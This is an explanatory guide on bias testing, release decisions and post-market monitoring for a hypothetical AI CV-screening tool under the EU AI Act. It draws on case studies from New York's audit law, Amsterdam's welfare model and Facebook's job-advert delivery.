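The provider could have tested only 149 CVs and allowed no errors, but a good tool that misreads one CV in 200 would then fail more often than it passed. With 390 CVs and up to three errors allowed, the same tool has an 87% chance of passing. In use, the rule that refers CVs with impossibly long experience would also send some of the eight people's CVs to a recruiter.

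### From a failed test to a signed report

On 12 July 2027, version 4.2 fails test 5, on foreign diplomas. In 126 of the 1,500 pairs, the tool recommends only the copy with the local diploma, and in 24 it recommends only the copy with the foreign one. The gap is 6.8 percentage points, and its 90% interval runs from 5.5 to 8.1, far above the tolerance of two points.

The model lead opens an incident report the same day. The ISO/IEC/IEEE template for incident reports includes the context, description, severity, priority, risk and current status. The action in the plan takes effect without a meeting, and the release is on hold.

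The testers trace the failed pairs through the tool stage by stage and find the problem in the first stage, the file reader. It left the degree level blank on 210 of the foreign copies and nine of the local ones because it doesn't recognise titles such as the Polish *inżynier*. The scoring model treats a blank as "no degree".

To confirm the cause, the testers fill in the missing levels by hand and run the pairs again. The gap falls from six points to one, so the blanks explain nearly all of it. If the gap had stayed at six, the fault would have been in the scoring model, and a better file reader would have been a waste of money.

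The corrections follow the order of preference in the risk management standard. According to VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide by a German association of electrical engineers, that order is safe design, then protective measures, then information and training for users. The developers first change the file reader so that it recognises the official titles of degrees from 40 countries. As a protective measure, the tool refers a CV to a recruiter if the level is still blank. In the instructions, the developers tell employers to review such CVs before filling any interview places.

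In September, the testers open data set B to retest the tool, now at version 4.3. The set contains new CVs and a new random selection of foreign diplomas. Some of the diplomas come from countries absent from set A, because otherwise the developers could pass by adding only the diploma titles that had failed. A second attempt also gives a bad tool another chance to pass by luck, so the plan requires a 95% interval for a retest.

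| Test 5 (illustrative figures) | Version 4.2, set A | Version 4.3, set B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Only the local-diploma copy recommended | 126 | 41 |
| Only the foreign-diploma copy recommended | 24 | 29 |
| Gap | 6.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Confidence interval | 5.5 to 8.1 (90%) | −0.3 to 1.9 (95%) |
| Result | Fail | Pass |

Version 4.3 also passes the other nine tests on set B. The model lead then writes the test completion report. The template's headings include deviations from the plan, residual risks and reusable material, and the report has an entry under each.

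Set B contained only 1,290 qualified applicants aged 55 and over instead of the planned 1,400. The test still passed, because the confidence interval allows for the smaller number. The tool now refers 3.2% of the foreign-diploma copies to a recruiter, compared with 1.2% of the local-diploma copies, so the residual risk is that people who studied abroad will wait longer more often. Set A will be reused in the regression suite.

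A tool can pass ten tests and still be unacceptable as a whole. An applicant might have a foreign diploma, a career break and a gap due to illness. If each lowered her chances by just under two points and the effects added up, her chances would fall by nearly six points. prEN 18228 has a separate clause on the overall residual risk, and VDE notes that a provider may not market the system if that risk is unacceptable. The report therefore includes a small extra test on CVs that combine all three.

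On 1 October, the responsible people sign and date the report. The July report, with its failure, stays in the file beside it.

### Faults that can ruin a plan

An inspector may be able to tell that a provider set its thresholds after seeing the results by comparing the plan's change history with the test log. If the log shows the 6.8-point gap on 12 July and the history shows the tolerance rising from two points to seven on 14 July, the provider would find it hard to defend the change. If the plan has no history, a tolerance just above the measured gap is a warning sign, as is a different limit for each group without a stated reason. The provider may also have changed the pass rule. Version 4.2 would fail even with a tolerance of seven points, because its interval extends to 8.1, so to pass it the provider would also have to drop the interval and compare only the central figure.

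An inspector can easily recognise a report that gives only average accuracy, because it has one large percentage and no results by group or type of CV. Such an average would have hidden the fault in version 4.2. If 3% of applicants hold a foreign diploma, a 6.8-point gap among them changes the overall recommendation rate by only 0.2 points. The inspector should ask for the number of people behind each figure, which a provider who tested the groups can supply in minutes.

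Plans that don't specify what to do when a test fails tend to use words such as "monitor" or "investigate further", with no named person or deadline. The same failure then appears in two successive reports, still marked "open". A related problem is a plan in which every action is a new warning in the instructions. VDE treats warnings as a last resort, and using them first leaves the employer to deal with a fault that the provider could have corrected.

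Reports often use the phrase "no significant difference" for groups that were too small to test. If there were only eight disabled applicants, for example, a finding that the tool recommended 50% of them and 50% of other applicants is weak evidence of equal treatment. Rates of exactly 0%, 50% or 100% are a reason to check the group's size. Marking a group that is too small as "not yet tested" is more useful than marking it as a pass, because the employer then knows where to be careful and the provider knows which CVs to collect next.

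## Who does the testing and what stops a release

In the plan for the CV tool, the model lead is responsible for the test on foreign diplomas, opens the incident report if the tool fails and writes the final report. That is a reasonable way to get the test done, since the model lead knows the tool best. But the model lead should not decide alone that a gap of two percentage points is tolerable, or that a tool with a larger gap may go on sale.

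### Dividing the work

The AI Act makes the provider responsible for testing but does not require it to separate developers from testers. One workable division is:

| Role | Work on the CV tool | Decision to share or leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Defines the intended purpose and estimates how many applicants each error would affect | Whether to release after a failed test |
| Data scientists | Build the model and trace failures to their cause | The tolerances and the choice of test data |
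| Testers | Hold the sealed test data, run the tests and report the results | How much harm to applicants is acceptable |
| Lawyers | Identify the protected groups and the legal limits on data and remedies | Whether the statistical evidence is strong enough |
| Recruiters and other experts | Judge who is qualified and suggest unusual careers | Whether past hiring was fair |
| Applicants' organisations | Point out harms the company has missed and comment on the tolerances | The release itself, for which the provider stays liable |

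Developers who have seen a four-point gap on the validation data can easily find good reasons for a five-point limit, perhaps without noticing. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) uses the term "discrimination-hacking" for the deliberate version, in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the best-looking figure. The data scientists still need a say because they know what is technically feasible, but they can give that evidence to a small group that sets the limit without them.

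Who is in that group also affects whom the provider tests for. Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying shaped New York City's law on hiring tools, including its lack of attention to age, disability and pregnancy. A meeting of engineers and sales staff could easily overlook the same people.

Some work is not assigned to any of the roles. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks on human oversight, such as confirming that a person can override the system, and classify them all as controls rather than tests. A lawyer could complete them from documents without anyone watching a recruiter use the tool, so the provider has to assign someone to test the tool and the recruiter together.

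A firm of twelve people can't staff six separate roles, but it can keep whoever trains the model from also setting the limits, for example by having a director and an outside adviser set them.

### Release gates

A release gate is a point that a new version cannot pass until it meets certain conditions. According to Naderi and colleagues, the quality management standard EN 18286 has gates for verification and validation. Verification checks the system against its specification, and validation checks whether the system serves its intended purpose.

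The ten tests in the plan take weeks and use up sealed data, while developers may change the instructions to a language model several times a week. The provider therefore needs cheaper tests for everyday changes:

| Gate | Tests | Who can let the version through |
|---|---|---|
| Every change to code, instructions or settings | Exact checks of the ordinary code, the regression suite and 300 pairs of CVs | The software, if everything passes; otherwise a tester |
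| Retraining or a new language model | The same, plus group comparisons on the validation set and a back-to-back comparison with the version on sale | The head of testing |
| Release to customers | All ten planned tests on sealed data | A release board |

The 300 pairs can reliably catch only large faults. If 7% of pairs normally get different decisions, and neither copy is favoured overall, the measured gap has a standard error of 1.5 points. A gate that stops any version with a measured gap above three points will then stop about one harmless change in 20 by chance. It would catch the fault with foreign diplomas, a gap of 6.8 points, about 98% of the time. But a version with a true gap of 2.5 points would pass more often than not, although it breaches the plan's tolerance of two points. Versions that pass this gate therefore still need the sealed tests.

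The release board might consist of a director who is not under pressure to launch on schedule, a lawyer and the head of testing. The model lead attends to answer questions but has no vote. The board also decides whether the new version is a substantial modification of the one on sale, because that would require a new conformity assessment.

If the tool fails a planned test, the board should not simply accept the failure, because the provider has already declared that level of risk unacceptable. The board can either hold the release until the developers have fixed the fault or narrow the tool's intended purpose, and then have the tool retested.

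The board has more room for judgement when a failure falls outside the test plan. Suppose a tester finds in the last week that the tool misreads dates in three of 40 scanned CVs with handwritten corrections. If one CV in 5,000 has such corrections, employers receive about 40 a year through the tool, and it might misread three of them. The board could reasonably release the tool on condition that it refers these scans to a recruiter, once a tester has checked that the referral works.

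The board's record should give the number of people affected, the reasons for accepting the failure, the safeguard and the evidence that it works. It should also name those who agreed and anyone who objected. An expiry date on the exception is useful because temporary exceptions tend to become permanent without one. If the developers have not fixed the fault by that date, the board has to decide again.

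### Building on another company's model

If the CV tool uses another company's language model, the provider can ask for information under two sets of rules. Article 53 of the Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, such as the licence, the maximum input size and the type and origin of the training data. Suppliers of most open-source models are exempt, but companies using those models can examine them directly.

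Annex XII does not list error rates for different groups or known failures in reading documents. The provider has to negotiate for these in the written agreement that Article 25 requires. It should also ask for a fixed version of the model, several months' notice before the supplier withdraws it, and a promise not to train on the test CVs.

The provider has to run the group comparisons, paired tests and edge cases on the complete CV tool, even if the model's supplier provides detailed documentation. Karvonen and Marks showed that a model's bias can depend on details about the employer in the prompt, and the supplier cannot know which details the tool will add.

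It can do most of this without the supplier's help, because these tests need only inputs and outputs. But it can't find out for certain whether the test CVs were in the model's training data. Using newly written CVs reduces this problem.

The supplier relationship can also change who supervises the tool. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems that come from the same corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on, with some exceptions. The national authority still supervises a tool built on an unrelated company's model.

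### Conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Article 43 sets out which systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. For every area of Annex III except biometrics, the provider uses "internal control", which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (2024 text, SpringLex). This rule covers the CV tool.

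Internal control, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, has three steps. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring after release match that documentation. The procedure adds no tests, so the result depends on the quality of the test reports already in the file. After these checks, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking.

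| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| CV screening, credit scoring and other Annex III uses outside biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if those standards and specifications are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
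| AI in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

The guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* notes that people often wrongly believe all high-risk systems need a notified body. Naderi and colleagues, whose employer BSI sells assessments, state that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will have to undergo a third-party assessment, but Article 43 contradicts this.

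The European standards on bias and accuracy are delayed. If they are still drafts in December 2027 and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, every provider of a face-recognition system will need an outside assessment. If the system is intended for police or immigration authorities, the market surveillance authority does this assessment as the notified body.

Naderi and colleagues explain that a notified body may demand further evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

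Under certain conditions, the 2026 amendment lets bodies already approved under product safety laws assess AI in the products those laws cover for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, six months before the rules for such products apply, so these bodies will need approval under the AI Act to continue. The European Union also clarified that a product does not automatically need outside assessment because it contains AI. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product's own law allows it.

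### New York's law on outside audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, rather than rely on self-assessment. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can publish a very large gap and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

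For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The same software could need an audit at one employer but not at another. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer needed one, which is the situation the study's title refers to.

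Employers also had a financial reason not to publish. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while publishing a poor result could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case. This may help explain why 96% of the ratios between groups in the reports the students found were above 0.8, the American rule of thumb.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race, and the researchers show that tools could often fall below the 0.8 ratio once applicants with missing data are counted.

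The required measure was also a poor match for how employers use scores. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, meaning equal rates. But if the employer interviews the top 200 scorers and 150 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

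In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

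The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to look for violations before receiving complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Its approach may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more staff, a new data analysis division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions.

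### What a single overall figure misses

Two studies from 2026 show that a tool or service can look fair in a New York-style audit and still treat groups differently. One of them, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), examined Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the researchers followed candidates through each stage in between, they found five disparities. A provider whose testers are responsible only for the first and last figures would also miss such disparities.

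*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's software, and argues that testers should analyse each position separately. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that 26% of black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied for positions where the software put their group at a disadvantage under the American four-fifths rule. These disadvantages did not show up in averages across positions.

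The provider is well placed to run this analysis if its contracts give it the data, because it can compare hundreds of employers and pool similar jobs. An employer with 60 applicants for one post can learn very little from its own data. The release board should therefore see results for each type of job as well as the overall figure.

### For and against self-assessment

The objection to self-assessment is that the same company chooses the tolerance, runs the tests, judges the results and signs the declaration, and it earns nothing from the tool until it goes on sale. No outsider has to see the file for a CV tool before then. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces self-assessment to the EU's product safety laws, which rely on standards and declarations rather than approval by a public authority. That model may suit lifts better than hiring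 tools, because people notice when a lift fails, but rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

The practical argument for self-assessment is that member states are still designating notified bodies, so sending every recruitment and credit tool through them could delay both launches and corrections. The provider also has the data, the code and the staff who understand both. In New York, by contrast, the duty falls on employers, who mostly lease their tools. *Null Compliance* notes that neither employers nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's system and training data.

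New York's record is therefore weaker evidence for compulsory outside audits than it appears. Its auditors were independent, but they worked with incomplete data and a poor measure, and the city rarely checked the results. Passing an outside audit can even do harm if buyers then stop asking questions. Dunham describes employers who ask the vendor for an audit report, see that the tool passed and ask nothing more.

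The EU's rules avoid some of New York's faults. Providers must set thresholds. A provider that relies on the exemption for low-risk uses within Annex III must also document its reasons and register the system, so authorities can see who has opted out. But a provider that wrongly believes its tool falls outside Annex III altogether creates no such record. The EU also does not require providers to publish the test results.

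On balance, self-assessment is defensible for CV tools only if authorities regularly inspect the files and repeat some of the tests. If they don't, the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas through a delegated act under Article 43, without a new law. A provider can also pay an outside expert to review its tolerances and repeat a few tests. This costs much less than a full assessment and would catch many errors that developers miss in their own work.

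### Regulatory sandboxes

A provider that wants an authority's opinion before release can apply to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for developing and testing a system for a limited time. The provider and the authority agree on a plan, which can include a trial in real conditions. Small companies get priority. The European Union's 2026 amendment allows the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises.

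Taking part is voluntary, and the incentives are mixed. Ahern points out that the authority can't relax the Act's rules during the trial and that a successful exit gives no presumption of conformity, whereas following a harmonised standard does. Companies may also worry about confidentiality. A provider that takes part gets a written exit report, which authorities and notified bodies must take into account favourably. It is also protected from fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

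The idea of regulatory sandboxes comes from financial regulation, where Ahern finds little empirical research on whether they work. Some studies link them to more investment in financial technology companies, but policymakers report mixed effects on competition. These findings don't show whether sandboxes make products safer or less biased.

The most useful question for the CV tool's provider to ask in a sandbox is whether a five-point gap between women and men is acceptable, since no official limit exists. The provider should ask before the final tests, while it can still collect the extra data a tighter limit would require. Ahern warns that national sandboxes may interpret the Act differently and that companies may shop around for the most lenient one, so the provider should be careful about relying on the answer in other countries. A French authority, for example, may not accept a tolerance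 that a German one approved.

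## Testing in real use and after release

Article 60 of the AI Act allows providers to test a system on real people before release, outside a sandbox, if they meet a list of conditions. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this option, previously limited to Annex III uses such as CV screening, to medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I. Under a new Article 60a, member states may also allow trials of AI in cars, aircraft and other Section B products.

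### Trials on real applicants

The main conditions below come from the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Condition | In a trial of the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Plan | The provider sets out the aims, method, places, people, dates and monitoring, and sends the plan to the market surveillance authority. |
| Approval | The authority has 30 days to answer. Silence counts as approval, unless national law does not allow tacit approval. |
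| Registration | The provider enters the trial in the EU database. Only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry, unless the provider agrees to make it public. |
| Time limit | The trial lasts up to six months. The provider can add six more if it first notifies the authority and explains why. |
| Consent | Each applicant agrees beforehand, after learning the trial's purpose and duration, the right to refuse or leave, and how to have a recommendation reversed. |
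| Reversal | The recruiter can disregard or undo any recommendation. |
| Oversight | Qualified staff at the provider and the employer supervise the trial, and a written agreement divides their responsibilities. |

An applicant can leave the trial at any time, without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask the provider to delete their data. After a serious incident, the provider must limit the harm immediately or, failing that, suspend or end the trial. The authority can inspect without notice, order changes, or stop the trial. If it orders changes or stops the trial, it must give its reasons and explain how the provider can challenge the decision.

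Few people feel free to refuse when a job is at stake, so applicants who decline the trial need an equal chance through a recruiter. If people with long employment gaps decline more often, the trial will include too few of the applicants the tool is most likely to misjudge. Reversing a rejection can't give an applicant the chance back once the employer has filled the post.

The least risky design has the tool score live applications while recruiters decide without seeing the scores. This shows how the tool performs on current applicants, but not how recruiters react to it. A second stage could show recruiters the recommendations for a random half of the vacancies.

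### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went through two similar stages in 2022 and 2023, before the Act was law, with a model called Smart Check. The model selected welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had previously done. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, but more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher success rate and no bias against vulnerable groups.

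The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The characteristics did not include sex, age or nationality.

Amsterdam measured fairness by the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The fullest technical account, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, puts this share at 17.7% for non-Dutch nationals and 13.7% for Dutch nationals. Among only the people flagged, the bias ran the other way, since 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch did not need investigating.

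The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training example counted. They gave more weight to applicants of Western nationality who had deserved investigation and to applicants of non-Western nationality who had not, and less weight to the rest. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

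The City of Amsterdam promised in the Dutch algorithm register that it would decide after a live pilot whether the new method was better for residents. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the corrected model, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation.

| | First model | Corrected model, before the pilot | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and non-Western applicants nearly twice as likely as Western ones | Almost equal | Dutch applicants more likely |
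| Sex | Men 14% more likely | Bias against men remained | Women 22% more likely |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the work went back to the caseworkers, who had biases of their own. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The pilot's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

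Some of the 22% difference may be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 5.3. Stopping was still a sound decision, because the pilot had not shown that the model was acceptable.

### What the earlier tests could not show

More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A difference of that size can ruin a model that looked good in the laboratory. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of the rest:

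| Per 1,000 applications | If half deserve investigation | If 7% deserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 49 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 70% | 15% |

The city could have predicted this problem by weighting its test results to match real applicants, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have solved it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in 2021. Investigators may also have judged live cases differently, since the city admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation. The city could have found either effect only by testing the system on current applications with real investigations.

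Pulitzer Center's account of the pilot describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city without a comparison. A provider should keep a random share of cases on the old method throughout a trial. Otherwise it can't tell whether worse results come from the model or from a more difficult set of applicants.

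Article 60 would make such a pilot hard to run today, because welfare applicants with something to hide would refuse consent and the exception for law enforcement probably doesn't cover a city's welfare department. The city could instead put the model into service after a full conformity assessment, but it would then learn about the reversed bias only through monitoring.

### What to track after release

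Fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". Article 72 of the Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout the system's life, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, which could leave makers of CV tools only three months to use them before they must comply.

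For the CV tool, the plan might track these measures for each group:

| Measure | Source | Possible meaning of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Tool's logs and the employer's group data, monthly | The tool or the applicants have changed |
| Share referred to a recruiter | The same | The tool is less certain about one group |
| Share of CVs with missing dates or degrees | The same | The file reader can't handle a new layout or a foreign title |
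| Share of recommendations that recruiters overturn | Employer, quarterly | Recruiters trust the tool more for one group than another |
| Interviews and job offers | Employer, quarterly | Equal recommendations are leading to unequal results |
| True positive rate | Expert panel, quarterly | The tool overlooks qualified people |

The draft bias standard recommends but does not require testing the figures on interviews and job offers. The employer can calculate these figures and send the provider only the totals.

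The provider also needs to notice when the applicants no longer resemble the test set. Banks often use the population stability index for this. It adds up the following for every category:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the test set has 50% office, 30% nursing and 20% warehouse applications, and this month's figures are 35%, 30% and 35%. The population stability index is about 0.14. A common rule of thumb treats 0.1 as worth investigating and 0.25 as a large shift. The index doesn't measure whether the shift matters, so the provider should next reweight its test results to the new mix and check that every gap is still within its tolerance.

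### Outcomes that nobody sees

Because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, its records can hide a bias. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the employer interviews everyone the tool recommends:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Recommended | 400 | 300 |
| Recommended and qualified | 320 | 240 |
| Qualified share of those recommended | 80% | 80% |
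| Share of qualified applicants recommended | 80% | 60% |

The employer doesn't see the 80 qualified men and 160 qualified women whom the tool rejected. The interviews show only that 80% of the recommended men and 80% of the recommended women are qualified, so the tool looks fair to the employer.

The expert panel that checks the test labels can look for qualified applicants in a random sample of rejected applications. With 200 from each sex, the panel would find about 27 qualified men and 46 qualified women, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The employer could also interview a small random share of the rejected applicants without telling the interviewers which ones they are. This takes more time, but it shows how those people do in a real interview. Random sampling would also work for welfare checks, where errors in unflagged applications normally stay hidden.

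Even visible outcomes arrive late. If employers assess new staff after a year, a fault that begins in January 2028 won't show up in their records until 2029. By then, another 200,000 people will have applied at the rate in the test plan. The provider therefore needs alarms on the measures it can see immediately.

### An alarm threshold with numbers

Suppose the tool normally recommends 30% of men and 29% of women. With 200,000 applications a year, half of them from women, it receives about 8,330 from each sex every month. The standard error of the monthly gap is:

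√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 8,330) = 0.0071, or 0.71 percentage points

The provider sets the alarm three standard errors above the normal gap of one point, at 3.1 points.

| True gap | Chance of an alarm in one month | Chance within three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point (normal) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 3 points | 44% | 83% |
| 5 points | Over 99% | Almost certain |

An alarm set at two standard errors would detect problems sooner. But a provider tracking 20 groups would then get a false alarm about every two months, and its staff might start ignoring the alarms.

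Small groups need to be measured over a longer period. If 3% of applicants have a foreign diploma, the tool receives about 500 such applications a month. Under the three-error rule, the measured gap must then grow by 6.2 points to trigger the alarm, and a true increase of five points would trigger it only about a quarter of the time. Combining three months of data lowers the threshold to 3.6 points and raises the chance of detecting a five-point increase to 88%.

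When an alert is triggered, the provider first reruns a fixed set of old CVs through the tool. If their scores have changed, the tool itself has changed, perhaps because the supplier has updated the language model. If the scores are the same, the applicants or the employers' settings have probably changed. The monitoring plan should specify who makes this check, the deadline, such as five working days, and what happens if the gap persists. For example, recruiters could read every application until the provider has found the cause.

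### When to repeat the full set of tests

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which AGORA's copy of the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by describing its yearly retraining in advance, as long as the purpose stays the same, but it still has to check that the retrained tool meets the requirements.

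A system can keep the same accuracy and still no longer be the one the provider assessed. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, imagines hospital software that sorts emergency patients by priority. A disease outbreak brings in more elderly patients, so the provider retrains the model every night for a month and adds new fairness rules. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays the same, but clinicians no longer recognise the system and want a full reassessment. Ferrario proposes treating it as the same system only if its function, requirements and how well it meets them are unchanged, apart from changes the provider specified in advance. This is stricter than the Act's definition, but it is a sensible basis for deciding when to retest.

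| Event | Response for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| The provider retrains the model, or the supplier replaces it | Full retest on new CVs |
| A monitoring alarm leads to a change in the scoring | Full retest after the correction |
| The applicants no longer match the test set | New test data and a full retest |
| An employer wants a cut-off outside the tested range | Group comparisons and paired tests at that cut-off before the employer uses it |
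| The provider adds a new country, language or kind of job | Full retest, and a new conformity assessment if the intended purpose changes |
| A complaint reveals a new edge case | Targeted test, then a permanent place in the regression suite |

### What the employer must do

Under Article 26 of the Act, the employer must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to believe that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. For example, if interviews for women halve after an update, the employer can't just leave the matter to the software company.

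Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. This duty, set out in Article 27, covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to assess the CV tool, while an ordinary private employer would not. The hospital would also have to send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission is accepting comments on its draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

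The hospital can start with the provider's test results, but they don't cover local conditions. It has to add information about who applies there, how its recruiters use the ranked list and where a rejected applicant can complain.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a CV tool can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. The provider must report the incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system is linked to the incident, or is reasonably likely to be. Under the European Union's amendment, the provider reports to the AI Office instead if that office supervises the system.

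| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including discrimination | 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement across several countries | 2 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. This matters for bias because the legal analysis of a statistical gap may take longer than the 15-day reporting deadline. An employer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform both the provider and the authority.

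The provider must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Before correcting the fault, the developers should save a copy of the version involved, with its settings and logs, and notify the authority. In the meantime, the employer can stop using the tool. The authority must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and it must take appropriate measures within seven days.

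### Facebook's job adverts

Monitoring depends on someone inside the provider or the employer looking for the problem, but outsiders found the bias in how Facebook delivered job adverts. Eight months before the French ruling of October 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had also ruled that the algorithm's delivery of these adverts was discriminatory. Napolitano writes that both decisions followed the Global Witness investigation, which found that in France women made up 93% of the people shown adverts for preschool teachers and 6% of those shown adverts for mechanics. Researchers have found similar patterns in Germany, Switzerland and the United States.

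Meta, Facebook's owner, told the French regulator that its algorithms aim adverts at the people most interested in them, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. Meta rejected the ruling. The comparison is weak for jobs because anyone can buy the sports magazine, but a woman who is never shown the mechanic's advert doesn't know she missed it. Past clicks also reflect which jobs people already thought were open to them, so an algorithm that relies on those clicks can preserve old divisions without anyone intending it.

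The rulings also show why providers are expected under Article 72 to consider how their system interacts with other AI systems. If nearly everyone who sees a job advert is a man, nearly all the applicants will probably be men. A CV tool could then recommend 30% of the men and 30% of the women, and so pass every group comparison, while almost all the jobs went to men. Its provider would notice this only by tracking who applies as well as whom the tool recommends.

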